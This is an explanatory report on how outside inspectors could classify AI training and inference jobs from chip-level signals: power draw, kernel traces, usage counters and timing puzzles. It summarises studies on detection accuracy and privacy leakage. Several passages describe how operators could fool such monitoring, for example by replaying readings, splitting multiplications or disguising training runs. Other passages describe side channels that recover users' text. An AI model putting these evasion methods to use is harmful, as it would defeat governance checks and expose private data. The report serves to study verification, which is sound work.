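# What outside inspectors can learn about AI training and inference jobs from hardware-level observation

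## What a chip carries out and what an inspector wants to know

In AI governance, workload monitoring means finding out what jobs a collection of AI chips is running without relying on the operator's word. The operator is whoever controls the chips and their software. The inspector is the outside party that checks the operator, such as a regulator, treaty body or auditor. The chips are accelerators, built for the parallel arithmetic of AI; the best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Inspectors can rarely read the operator's code or open its models, so they work from traces, such as the electricity a chip draws, the readings it reports about itself, the traffic on its network cables and the bill for its time.

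The two kinds of job that matter most are training and inference, and the same chips can do both. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a model with its weights fixed to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question.

Governments take an interest in the hardware because AI development uses so much of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies' potential role in AI regulation, puts the clusters behind the most advanced models at thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the frontier close to hundreds of thousands by early 2025. Chips in these numbers need a physical site and a power supply, whereas code and data fit on a disk and can be copied in minutes. Locating the chips does not show what they are being used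 for, and Baker and colleagues list that gap among the reasons verification is hard.

### From job to instruction

An AI job, or workload, runs as ordinary software on a host processor, which sends the accelerator a long series of kernels rather than a single command such as "train this model". A kernel is a small program that the chip runs as one unit, such as one that multiplies two matrices or adds two lists of numbers. A compiler translates each kernel into the chip's own instructions before it runs. For NVIDIA hardware, Doubleword's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* follows this translation file by file, from source code to an intermediate language named PTX and then to SASS, the instructions that the chip executes. The tools in NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* print the assembly code of every kernel in a compiled program, so anyone who has the program file can read the instructions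 it contains for the chip.

A GPU runs instructions on its streaming multiprocessors, a block repeated many times across the chip. Each has ordinary arithmetic cores, some fast local memory and a scheduler that, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*, issues instructions on every clock cycle. In NVIDIA GPUs since the Volta generation, each also has tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices. A TPU is more specialised still. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, published in 2025 by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the chip as essentially a matrix-multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory.

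Chip designers made this bet because a neural network is "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications", in the words of the textbook's chapter *All About Rooflines*. Each layer of a model multiplies a table of numbers representing the input by a table of weights. If the input has B rows and D columns, and the weights have D rows and F columns, the multiplication takes about 2BDF FLOP (floating-point operations, here multiplications and additions). The data the chip must move grows more slowly than the arithmetic. Doubling B, D and F multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. Large matrix multiplications therefore keep the arithmetic units busy, which few other computations do, and this is much of the reason AI developers favour models made of them.

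How busy the arithmetic units stay depends on how fast the chip can compute and how fast it can read memory. An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format common in AI, and can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, a ratio of just under 300 FLOP per byte. A kernel that does more arithmetic than that for each byte it reads is compute-bound, and runs the arithmetic units at close to full speed. A kernel that does less is memory-bound, and leaves them idle while data arrives. When a chip multiplies a batch of B tokens (words or pieces of words) by a table of 16-bit weights, it does roughly B FLOP per byte read. The arithmetic units therefore run at close to full speed when the chip handles thousands of tokens at once, and are mostly idle when it handles only a few. This difference affects how much power the chip draws, which is why an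 inspector can learn about a job without seeing its code.

### One training step

Training repeats one cycle thousands or millions of times. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), for which Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing into a single GPU, divides the cycle into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update.

In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model layer by layer and compare the model's prediction of each next token with the actual next token. The size of the error is called the loss. In the backward pass, the chips work back from the loss to the first layer and calculate a gradient for each weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. In the optimizer update, they use the gradients to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

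The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, for a reason that How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives in a few lines. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs A by its weights B to produce C, and write L for the loss. Going backwards, the chip needs two products:

- ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), the gradient for the layer's own weights;
- ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, which hands the error on to the layer before.

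For each multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two, each taking as much arithmetic as the original. The forward pass therefore takes 2 FLOP per weight per token and the backward pass takes 4, so a training step takes about 6 where inference takes 2. The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward arithmetic is a rule of thumb. The research group Epoch AI finds that it drops to one-to-one in a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass gradients to, and can reach three-to-one when batches are small. An operator who wants to hide training still has to do this arithmetic somewhere, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat the extra energy it uses as a physical constraint on anyone trying to evade detection.

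The optimizer update reads and rewrites every weight but does little arithmetic on each, so Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit it. Power dips during the update, and in their recordings this brief dip makes training stand out more than the heavy arithmetic around it does.

Training also takes far more memory than running the finished model. For a model with 13 billion weights, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives training figures of roughly 40 gigabytes for the weights, 100 for the optimizer's records, and around 2,500 for the intermediate results needed for the backward pass. Running the finished model takes 26 gigabytes for one copy of the weights, plus working space. One H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it can hold the running model but only a small fraction of the training job. Training at this scale therefore spreads over many chips, which must keep exchanging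 data.

### One inference request

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prompt processing or prefill, the chip runs all the prompt's tokens through the model together and stores some of the intermediate results in a KV cache so that it does not have to compute them again. In the second, called generation, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next, until the answer is complete. Neither stage includes a backward pass or an optimizer update, so the weights do not change.

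Prefill and generation use a chip very differently. A prompt of a thousand tokens is a large batch, so prefill is compute-bound and looks much like the forward pass of training. Each step of generation handles only one token per request but still has to read all the weights. With one user, an H100 running the 13-billion-weight model would need nearly 8 milliseconds per step to read the weights and less than 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

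Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, since the chip can read the weights once for the whole batch. On an H100, it takes about 300 simultaneous requests to make the main multiplications compute-bound. But each request needs its own KV cache. For LLaMA 2-13B, an open model from Meta, a cache for 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, so 300 such requests would need about two terabytes. Newer models have much smaller caches, so batch sizes have risen. A well-run service with long prompts and large batches may therefore work its chips nearly as hard as a training run does, so an inspector can't assume that inference always leaves chips underused.

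### The questions, from easiest to hardest

An inspector wants to answer seven questions but can answer only the first few from a chip reading. The levels beyond the chip are the machine (a single computer, often with eight accelerators), the cluster of linked machines, the paying customer's account, and the project, meaning the code, data and plans behind the job.

| Question | Layer that holds the answer | What an inspector would look at |
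|---|---|---|
| Is the chip active? | Chip | Power draw, reported utilisation |
| How much did it compute? | Chip and machine, added up over the cluster | Hours of use, chip speed, utilisation |
| Is the job AI? | Chip and machine | Patterns of arithmetic, memory use and power |
| Is it training or inference? | Chip, machine and cluster | Signs of a backward pass or optimizer update, traffic between machines |
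| Which model and data? | Project | Code, weights, datasets |
| Who ordered it? | Customer account | Identity and payment records |
| For what purpose? | Project | Plans, contracts, the people involved |

The order follows the work of an inspector who starts at the chip. No measurement of a chip can identify who ordered a job, though a cloud company's billing clerk could know that before knowing anything else about the job.

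An inspector can easily tell whether a chip is active, because a working chip draws more power than an idle one. The amount of computation is harder to measure, since a busy chip can still be computing slowly, but even a rough total is useful. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a customer's total computation is an upper bound on the computation used by any single job. If that total is below a legal limit, no single training run on those machines can have exceeded the limit, so the inspector doesn't need to know what the jobs were.

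Workload classification means deciding what type of job is running from signals that don't show its content. The first step is to distinguish AI from other uses of accelerators, such as rendering video, simulating physics, and mining cryptocurrency. The next is to distinguish training from inference. Observing a single chip gives only part of the answer, because a chip used for training may belong to a student's experiment on one machine or to a run across ten thousand chips. To learn the size of the run, the inspector has to know which machines are working together.

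Hardware readings reveal almost nothing about which model a job trains or what data it uses. A language model trained on medical journals and one trained on malicious software can run the same kernels on tables of the same size. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts the data available to cloud companies into customer, billing, cluster, machine and workload records. The companies already collect the first three, and some also collect machine-level readings. Cloud services are typically designed so that the companies cannot inspect workload records, which include the code and the training data. Only these records could establish which model a job trained and on what data.

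A job's purpose is even harder to determine. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring large training runs, that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Often even the code and data may be the same. For example, once a model has been trained to find security flaws, people can use it to repair those flaws or to exploit them for theft.

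### Three inspectors with different access

How far down the list an inspector gets depends on who controls the machines. A cloud provider watching a customer is best placed. In Rahman and Tajdari's account, the customer controls the programs it runs, but not the host's operating system, the software that divides machines among customers, or the hardware. The provider can therefore trust its own measurements. It also knows who pays, although customers can falsify much of what they say about themselves. It cannot see the customer's code and data, or anything the customer runs elsewhere, so a customer that splits a training run among several providers may look small to each.

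A regulator watching a company that has its own data centres lacks the first of these advantages, because the company controls all the software, including the software that reads the chips' sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such an operator could report readings it never took, or replay old ones from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. For this case, Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that protective hardware stops the operator from altering the readings or feeding in false ones. However, Shavit notes that domestic authorities can fine or prosecute violators and require companies to keep records, which gives a company a reason to comply even where the instruments are weak.

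Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine the United States and China each checking the other's compliance with a treaty, with well-resourced state agencies doing the cheating. Satellites and spies can help inspectors find data centres, but Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider them of limited use for learning what the chips compute. Inspectors need the inspected state's cooperation for that, and even a state that complies has reason to hold back, because whatever it shows to prove compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

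Baker and colleagues split the treaty body's task in two. The inspected state declares what its chips are running, and the inspectors check that the declared jobs are what the state claims. They must also check that no large jobs are missing from the declaration, which is harder because they have to rule out undeclared jobs on every chip the state owns.

### Why limits on training depend on telling it from inference

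Many proposed rules restrict large training runs and leave inference alone. Rahman and Tajdari cite one example, a 2025 treaty proposal that would monitor training above a set amount of computation and restrict or prohibit some of it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, traces the focus on training to a period when models' capabilities came from training compute. Shavit also gives a practical reason for it. Once a model exists, anyone who holds its weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, so a powerful model is hardest to hide during training.

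An inspector can't enforce such a rule by counting chips or computation. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a former US executive order, in a little under ten months. The total would be the same whether they trained one enormous model, trained fifty modest ones or answered customers' questions. An inspector who knows only the total must either treat a lawful chatbot service as a suspected violation or trust the operator's account. Classifying the work can avoid this choice, and in tests detectors now separate training from other work with better than 95% accuracy.

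*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for enforcing rules through chips, cautions that the boundary between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as models gain more from extra computation at inference and from small adjustments after the main training run. Reinforcement learning already combines the two. A model writes many answers, a scoring program grades them, and then an optimizer changes the weights. The chips that generate the answers are doing inference by any physical measure, and they may account for much of the job's computation. A rule that caps training has to state whether that computation counts toward the cap.

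## Reading the instructions and kernels a chip runs

The most detailed record of a job an inspector could request is a kernel trace, which lists in order every kernel a chip ran and how long each took. Programmers collect traces with a profiler, a tool for finding out why code is slow. The profiler can also measure what the chip was doing during each kernel. With full traces from every chip, an inspector could usually tell training from inference, but the purpose of most of the inference would remain unclear. The traces would also expose much that operators and their customers have reason to keep private.

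### What a trace contains

*Warpline* (2026), a tool for AI agents that write faster kernels, collects 19 series of measurements from Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for individual kernels. Four cover arithmetic, including how busy the tensor cores are. Six cover memory traffic, six count groups of threads stuck waiting, and three track how much of the chip's local storage the kernel has reserved. The measurements come from a separate run, so *Warpline* has to line them up with its own trace afterwards. A programmer can run the same kernel twice, but this is awkward for an inspector watching a live service, which never receives quite the same requests again.

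The matrix sizes are probably the most useful part, because they follow from the model's design. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side-channel attacks, gives an example from image recognition. If a layer's weights form a 64 × 576 matrix and its input has 64 channels, each filter covers 576/64 = 9 points of the image, a 3 × 3 square. Nearly all language models use the standard transformer design, in which a layer of width d has about 12d² weights. If a trace shows the same short series of kernels repeating 80 times on matrices 8,192 wide, the model has roughly 64 billion weights. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the order and layout of the operations "are essentially the model architecture".

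A trace also shows the number format, such as 16-bit or 8-bit, which may not be apparent from total chip time. In AMD's *When a Faster Kernel Doesn’t Speed Up Serving*, engineers compared two runs of the same workload, one with an 8-bit KV cache and one with a 16-bit KV cache. Total chip time differed by only 0.08%, so they sorted the kernels in the traces into categories. They suggest using a language model to interpret the long kernel names, but they would not accept a conclusion without evidence from the source code. An inspector usually has no source code, and the operator chooses the names. Even when the format is known, it only hints at whether a job is training or inference, because operators often use 8 bits or fewer for inference but some developers also train in 8 bits.

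Kernel types give an inspector limited information about an inference job. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that the five most time-consuming kernels did three kinds of work: matrix multiplication, attention, and simple operations on one number at a time. Matrix multiplication dominated both prompt processing and generation, so an inspector needs the memory traffic and matrix sizes to tell the two stages apart. Prompt processing multiplies matrices with more rows than generation does.

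Jobs that span many chips also run kernels that send data between them. In inference, the chips exchange intermediate results, and the amount depends on the number of tokens. In training, chips working on different parts of a batch must also combine their gradients, one per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights and 16-bit gradients, that means 140 gigabytes at every step, regardless of batch size.

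### Finding a training step in a trace

An inspector can recognise the backward pass from the matrix sizes. Suppose a chip multiplies 4,096 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers, by an 8,192 × 28,672 weight matrix. In training, two more multiplications with the same three dimensions follow later in the step.

| Operation | Tables multiplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 4,096 × 8,192 by 8,192 × 28,672 | 4,096 × 28,672: the layer's output |
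| Backward pass, for the weights | 8,192 × 4,096 by 4,096 × 28,672 | 8,192 × 28,672: one gradient per weight |
| Backward pass, for the layer before | 4,096 × 28,672 by 28,672 × 8,192 | 4,096 × 8,192: the error to pass back |

The layers also appear in reverse order, the last one first. A result with one entry for every weight is especially telling.

The optimizer update also looks different. With Adam, a very common optimizer, the chip reads each weight, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients, then writes back the weight and both averages. The kernels therefore run over arrays as large as the model. An inference service sometimes replaces all its weights to load a new model, but it copies them in without using gradients.

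An inspector should look for both the backward pass and the weight update, because computing gradients is not always training. Researchers who study how a model reaches its answers sometimes compute gradients and then discard them. Some methods of fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, freeze the original weights and train only small added tables, so the chip skips most of the weight gradients and the update is tiny. Compilers also merge several operations into one kernel, and an operator who expects an inspection can split a large multiplication into pieces. Matrix sizes are therefore good evidence about ordinary code but weaker evidence if someone has rewritten the code to mislead inspectors.

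### Counting the operations

The costs of the forward and backward passes give the standard estimates for a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token. If the model has N weights, also called parameters:

- inference takes about 2N FLOP per token;
- training takes about 6N FLOP per token.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for inference and 4.2 × 10¹¹ for training. Now suppose an inspector learns that a customer's chips have performed 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a machine with eight H100s could do in about 37 hours at 40% of its top speed. Two very different jobs fit:

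- 4.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ 4.2 × 10¹¹ = 1 billion training tokens;
- 4.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 3 billion inference tokens.

Neither would be unusual, since the first could be a fine-tuning run and the second a commercial chatbot. If the inspector doesn't know the model's size, there are many more possibilities, such as training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens.

The estimates are also rough. They leave out some of the arithmetic for attention, which grows with the length of the text. Developers who save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass use about 8N operations per token rather than 6N. Chips can also do more arithmetic than the model needs. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) examined generation on the H100's family of chips and found that NVIDIA's standard library works on blocks with more rows than a small batch can fill.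 One research kernel pads such batches to 8 rows instead of 64. A counter that includes the padding could therefore measure far more than 2N operations per token on a lightly used service.

A kernel trace would show whether the job in the 70-billion-parameter example is training or inference, since only training has a backward pass. If it is inference, the inspector still has to find out what the 3 billion tokens were for.

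### One trace, several purposes

Suppose a model answers 100,000 mathematics questions. The questions may come from paying students, or from a test of whether the model is ready for release. The operator may be saving the answers as synthetic data, text that one model writes and another trains on. Or a program may be grading the answers for reinforcement learning.

All four jobs can run the same inference kernels, in the same order, on matrices of the same size. The kernels depend on the model, software, number format, batch size and text length. A more detailed trace of the same chip would not help distinguish the jobs, because they differ in how the answers are used afterwards, usually on other machines.

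When a rule caps training, an inspector who counts only the kernels in training steps can miss a large share of the computation. If a developer has the 70-billion-parameter model write 3 billion tokens of attempts and then trains it on the best third, writing the attempts takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training on the remaining billion tokens takes another 4.2 × 10²⁰. The inspector would count half of the total. If the developer keeps only one token in thirty, the inspector would count about 9%.

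Timing offers some clues. Customers' requests tend to rise and fall over the day, while tests and synthetic-data jobs can work through a queue at full load. Reinforcement learning can be easier to spot because the chips that generate attempts need updated weights as training proceeds, and a trace of the whole cluster might show those weights arriving repeatedly. But an operator can store synthetic data and train on it months later at another site, and a company may decide long afterwards to train on its customers' conversations. To connect such inference jobs to training, an inspector needs evidence from outside the chip, such as job logs that record a purpose.

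### How much a detailed trace can reveal

A sufficiently detailed trace might still reveal a job's purpose. Attacks have shown that traces reveal a great deal. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes Cache Telepathy, a 2020 attack that inferred the sizes of a model's matrix multiplications from indirect signs. It cut the number of possible architectures for VGG-16, an image-recognition model, from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16, and for the more complicated ResNet-50 from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. An inspector whose trace lists the matrix sizes would not need to infer them.

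Computer Architecture Today, a blog by researchers in chip design, reports that side channels have leaked model architectures but that none can reliably recover the billions of weights in a large language model.

Hardware measurements may also carry information about training data. *TranScope* (2026) found that a processor's performance counters can differ between inputs that resemble a model's training data and inputs that don't, even when both have the same length and size. One of its comparisons for language models was between structured and random text. The models were small, from 4.4 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and some of the differences listed for the smallest were little more than a fifth of a standard deviation. These results fall far short of identifying the dataset used to train a frontier model.

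Mixture-of-experts models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The record of which experts were selected can reveal most of a user's text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) showed this in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that selects 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. They trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of text and the selections those tokens produced. Given only the selections for new text, in pieces of 32 tokens, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that processed one token at a time recovered 63.1%.

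This is possible because, by a rough count, the expert selections can carry far more information than is needed to identify a token. In every layer, the model selects 4 of 32 experts, which it can do in 35,960 ways. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the selections carry at most 206 bits of information per token, while picking one token from the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 takes fewer than 18. Much of the 206 bits is repetition or reflects context, but more than enough remains. Replacing some of the selections with random ones lowered the decoder's accuracy but did not prevent recovery.

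The experiment assumed that the attacker already had the selections from all 24 layers, and it tested the decoder only on the model it had learned from. The results also don't show how well the method works on texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens. An attacker could plausibly get the selections, though. Nuriyev and Kulp cite earlier work that inferred them from a GPU's performance counters. In a large service, different experts may also sit on different chips, so a record of when each chip was busy could reveal some of the selections.

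So the objection is right that a trace with enough detail could let an inspector read much of what users write, but this would help only somewhat in identifying a job's purpose. A long run of exam questions suggests a test, and questions about rashes and train times suggest a public service. But developers often write synthetic prompts to resemble customers' requests, and they also test models on real requests. Even an inspector who reads every word can't tell whether the operator later trains on the answers.

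### What instruments cannot show and what inspectors may not see

The chip holds the answers to some of an inspector's questions, but the inspector is not allowed to read them. Anthropic notes that inference requires full access to the model's inputs and weights and produces its outputs, so the chip has to handle all three in usable form. Other answers are not on the chip at all, so broader legal powers would not help an inspector find them there.

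| What the inspector wants to know | Is it on the chip? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix sizes and kernel order | Yes | Trade secrecy, since they reveal the architecture |
| Weights | Yes | Trade secrecy and the risk of theft |
| Prompts and answers | Yes | Users' privacy |
| Whether the operator later trains on the answers | No | It happens later, often on other machines |
| Why someone ordered the job | No | Only people and documents can show it |

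In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that careless monitoring of hardware could give governments a new means of surveillance and let them suppress legitimate activity. They also expect companies to worry about trade secrets and want rules on who may see the information and act on it. Nuriyev and Kulp advise operators to protect expert selections as carefully as the text itself, and not to log or export them under looser rules. An operator who follows this advice has a good reason to refuse a request for full traces.

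O'Gara and colleagues discuss hardware that would report only agreed facts about a job, such as how much computation it used, without revealing the model's weights. The inspector would not receive a detailed record from which they could learn many other things about the job.

### Wave and the cost of detailed counters

*Wave*, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, applies this idea to a cloud service's claim that its model has at least a certain number of parameters. It takes readings from Nsight Compute and searches for a model smaller than the claimed minimum that would explain them. If the claim is true, it should find none. The published tests set the claimed minimum at 75% of the model's real size, where finding a smaller model would be a false alarm, and at 125%, where failing to find one would be a miss. The tests cover versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on two consumer GPUs and an H100.

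A second set of tests checks a maximum model size. The operator tries to make a model look smaller by splitting its layers into several smaller multiplications. The published data include one case with no splitting, three in which the operator splits every layer, and ten in which it splits between one and five layers at random. All of them use a small test model with a width of 1,024, so they provide little evidence about disguises in a frontier model.

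Rahman and Tajdari say that *Wave* identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters per kernel, at an overhead of 1,200–5,300%. The accuracy figure calls for caution because it comes from a later paper by another team, and the instructions for *Wave*'s public code describe checks on model size but no test that sorts jobs by type. Rahman and Tajdari also describe the task as distinguishing families of inference, so the figure doesn't show how well such counters separate inference from training.

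At that overhead, a job that normally takes one hour would take between 13 and 54 hours. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the slowdown to Nsight Compute, which NVIDIA designed for debugging kernels, and they instead use readings that the chip reports once a second. An operator could not run a working data centre under such a profiler, but spot checks may be practical. *Wave*'s tests of minimum size generate only two tokens, so they would be quick even at a fiftieth of normal speed.

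### Testing chips whose readings nobody trusts

Traces and counters are useful only if the operator hasn't altered them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, considered the case in which a dishonest operator may control both the chip and its host computer. They gave the chip a task and timed its response, which should come late if the chip is busy with something else.

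Researchers tried three kinds of puzzle. The first is a trial-and-error search, similar to cryptocurrency mining, that occupies many cores and a lot of memory. The second is a long chain of calculations that runs on the chip's ordinary cores, with each step needing the result of the one before. The third is based on multiplying matrices 32,768 wide, which loads the tensor cores. On a T4, an older NVIDIA chip, a language model that used 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the search moderately, and one that used 9 gigabytes slowed it more. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzle more. By comparing the delays across puzzles, an inspector might learn which part of the chip another job is using.

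In a separate test of the chip's memory, the inspector fills 60 gigabytes with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that reads pieces scattered throughout it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the chip must fetch it over a slower link. In 550 measurements on an H100, the gap in response time between data kept on the chip and data moved to the host exceeded 350 milliseconds, which made the two cases easy to tell apart. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model alongside the data, the model displaced some of it and caused a detectable delay.

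The puzzles used extra power for as long as they ran, and the search and the chain of calculations noticeably slowed the language models running alongside them. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it took up three quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so it is more practical for chips that are supposed to be idle than for chips doing permitted work.

An operator could also pass the puzzle to another chip. Monfared and colleagues propose a safeguard based on small rounding differences between GPU models, but it can't distinguish two chips of the same model. They accept this limitation in their design. It is a serious gap for an inspector, because an operator could solve the puzzle on a spare H100 and claim that the answer came from a busy one.

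The delays show that something is competing for the chip, but not what it is. The competing jobs in these experiments were language models doing inference, and none compared training with inference. Monfared and colleagues left the choice of alarm thresholds to future work, so the tests do not yet have rates for false positives or missed violations.

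## Classifying jobs from the chip's own usage counters

Data-centre staff routinely read a few figures from each chip, such as its power draw and temperature, to spot faults and idle capacity. An inspector could use the same figures. They contain far less information than a kernel trace, so they are very easy to collect and reveal less confidential information. They can also separate training from inference, which nobody has yet shown the timing puzzles can do. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari reported a program that classified jobs correctly about 98% of the time using these figures alone. The result holds only if nobody has tampered with the readings.

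### The nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari used the NVIDIA Management Library, software that reads a GPU's built-in sensors, to record nine metrics once a second.

| Counter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which at least one kernel was running |
| Memory utilisation | Share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its main memory |
| Memory used | Amount of the chip's memory in use |
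| Power draw | Watts |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius |
| Core clock | Speed of the streaming multiprocessors |
| Memory clock | Speed of the memory |
| PCIe, sent | Data leaving the chip for the host computer |
| PCIe, received | Data arriving from the host computer |

NVIDIA GPUs have had these counters since the Pascal generation of 2016, and reading them does not measurably slow the job. None of the nine counters records the number of operations, matrix sizes, weights or text. GPU utilisation is the easiest to misread. When a chip generates text for a single user, utilisation can be close to 100% because some kernel is always running, even though most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle.

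Fixed thresholds on counters like these do not separate training from inference. A Harvard dashboard, documented in the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, sorts GPUs into 12 categories using more detailed counters than the nine above. If the tensor cores are active at least half the time and the multiprocessors at least 60% of the time, the dashboard assigns a category that covers "DL training or large-scale inference". Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of inference and other forward-only work on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training.

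The classifier therefore has to rely mainly on how the readings change over time. Training repeats the same step throughout the job, while the load on an inference service depends on what its users ask. At one sample per second, an inspector can't clearly see any cycle shorter than about two seconds.

### An earlier test at MIT

The method comes from data-centre management, where operators want to match jobs to suitable machines. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a university cluster and invited researchers to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job was running. Each example contained about 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors. In their own first attempts, a random forest did best, with 93.02% accuracy on readings from the middle of a job. The same method was only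 81.8% accurate on readings from the first minute, perhaps because jobs spend that minute loading data, which looks much the same for every network.

All the labelled jobs were AI training, so the challenge did not test whether counters can be used to distinguish training from inference, or even AI from other work. Policy papers have sometimes overstated what the MIT data shows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that classifiers trained on such datasets reach 95% accuracy "in identifying AI training", but a dataset that contains only training jobs could not establish that.

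The MIT result is also a reason for caution about privacy. Seven readings, taken about nine times a second, were enough to identify the network in most cases when the choice was among 26 known designs. Rahman and Tajdari call their similar counters privacy-preserving because they give no access to a model's weights, data or settings, but an operator with an unusual architecture to protect might still not want to share them.

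### From thirty seconds of readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into overlapping windows. Their main results use 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds. A window contains 30 readings of nine counters, or 270 numbers, from which their software calculates 166 features:

- 117 are ordinary statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the average, the maximum and the spread;
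- 15 measure how closely utilisation, power and memory use match their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier;
- the other 34 include the growth of memory use, regular cycles in power, the share of time spent idle, and the ratio of power to utilisation.

A random forest uses these features to estimate the probability that a window comes from training. It averages the answers of 400 decision trees, each a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. To build a tree, the software takes a random sample of windows already labelled as training or not. At each branch, it considers about a dozen randomly chosen features and picks the question that best separates training from everything else. Because the trees are built from different samples and features, they tend to make different mistakes, and averaging cancels out many of these mistakes.

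Whoever runs the classifier chooses the probability at which it flags a job. A regulator searching for secret training might set this threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company that does not want to accuse its customers would set it higher.

Combinations of features matter a good deal. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features using a fixed weight for each, reached 89.8% accuracy, against 98.2% for the forest. Another method based on decision trees did about as well as the forest, so the result does not depend on one particular algorithm.

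### Accuracy over 1,404 runs

The experiments consisted of 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were either idle or doing other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Nearly half of the training runs, 421, were disguised as something else.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. It classified 98.21% of windows correctly. It caught 98.90% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Shortening the windows to 5 seconds barely changed the accuracy, so an inspector could have a first answer within seconds.

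All the windows from one run stayed in the same group, but the classifier could still learn from other runs of the same job. Accuracy on unfamiliar jobs is a better guide to what an inspector would get. When the researchers left a whole job out of the training data and then tested the classifier on it, using only undisguised work, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a chip that serves customers around the clock would give an inspector about 88 false flags a day, because each day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows. A few unusual jobs probably cause most of the errors. If so, watching for longer would help less than it would if the errors were independent, because the same job would keep being misclassified. The share of flags that are real violations also depends on how rare violations are.

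A more serious problem is that the tests did not include inference services with many simultaneous users, a gap that Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge. These services are the most common innocent job in a commercial AI data centre, and they come closer than other inference to working a chip as hard as training does. Their false-positive rate remains unknown. The breakdown of the training runs also has no category for reinforcement learning, which would be one of the harder cases to classify because it alternates between writing answers and updating weights.

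The runs were also short and small. They took about 65 hours of clock time in all, or less than three minutes each on average, whereas a frontier training run can last for months. No run used more than eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion weights. Some features describe how memory use changes in a job's first 30 seconds, so an inspector who began watching halfway through could not calculate them.

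### Chips the classifier had not met

A regulator cannot collect labelled examples from every new chip before it goes on sale, so it matters whether a classifier works on chips it was not trained on. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of the nine GPU models in turn, trained on the other eight, and tested on the missing one. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine. For the B200, the newest data-centre chip in the set, they report 99.8% in their table and 99.4% in their text.

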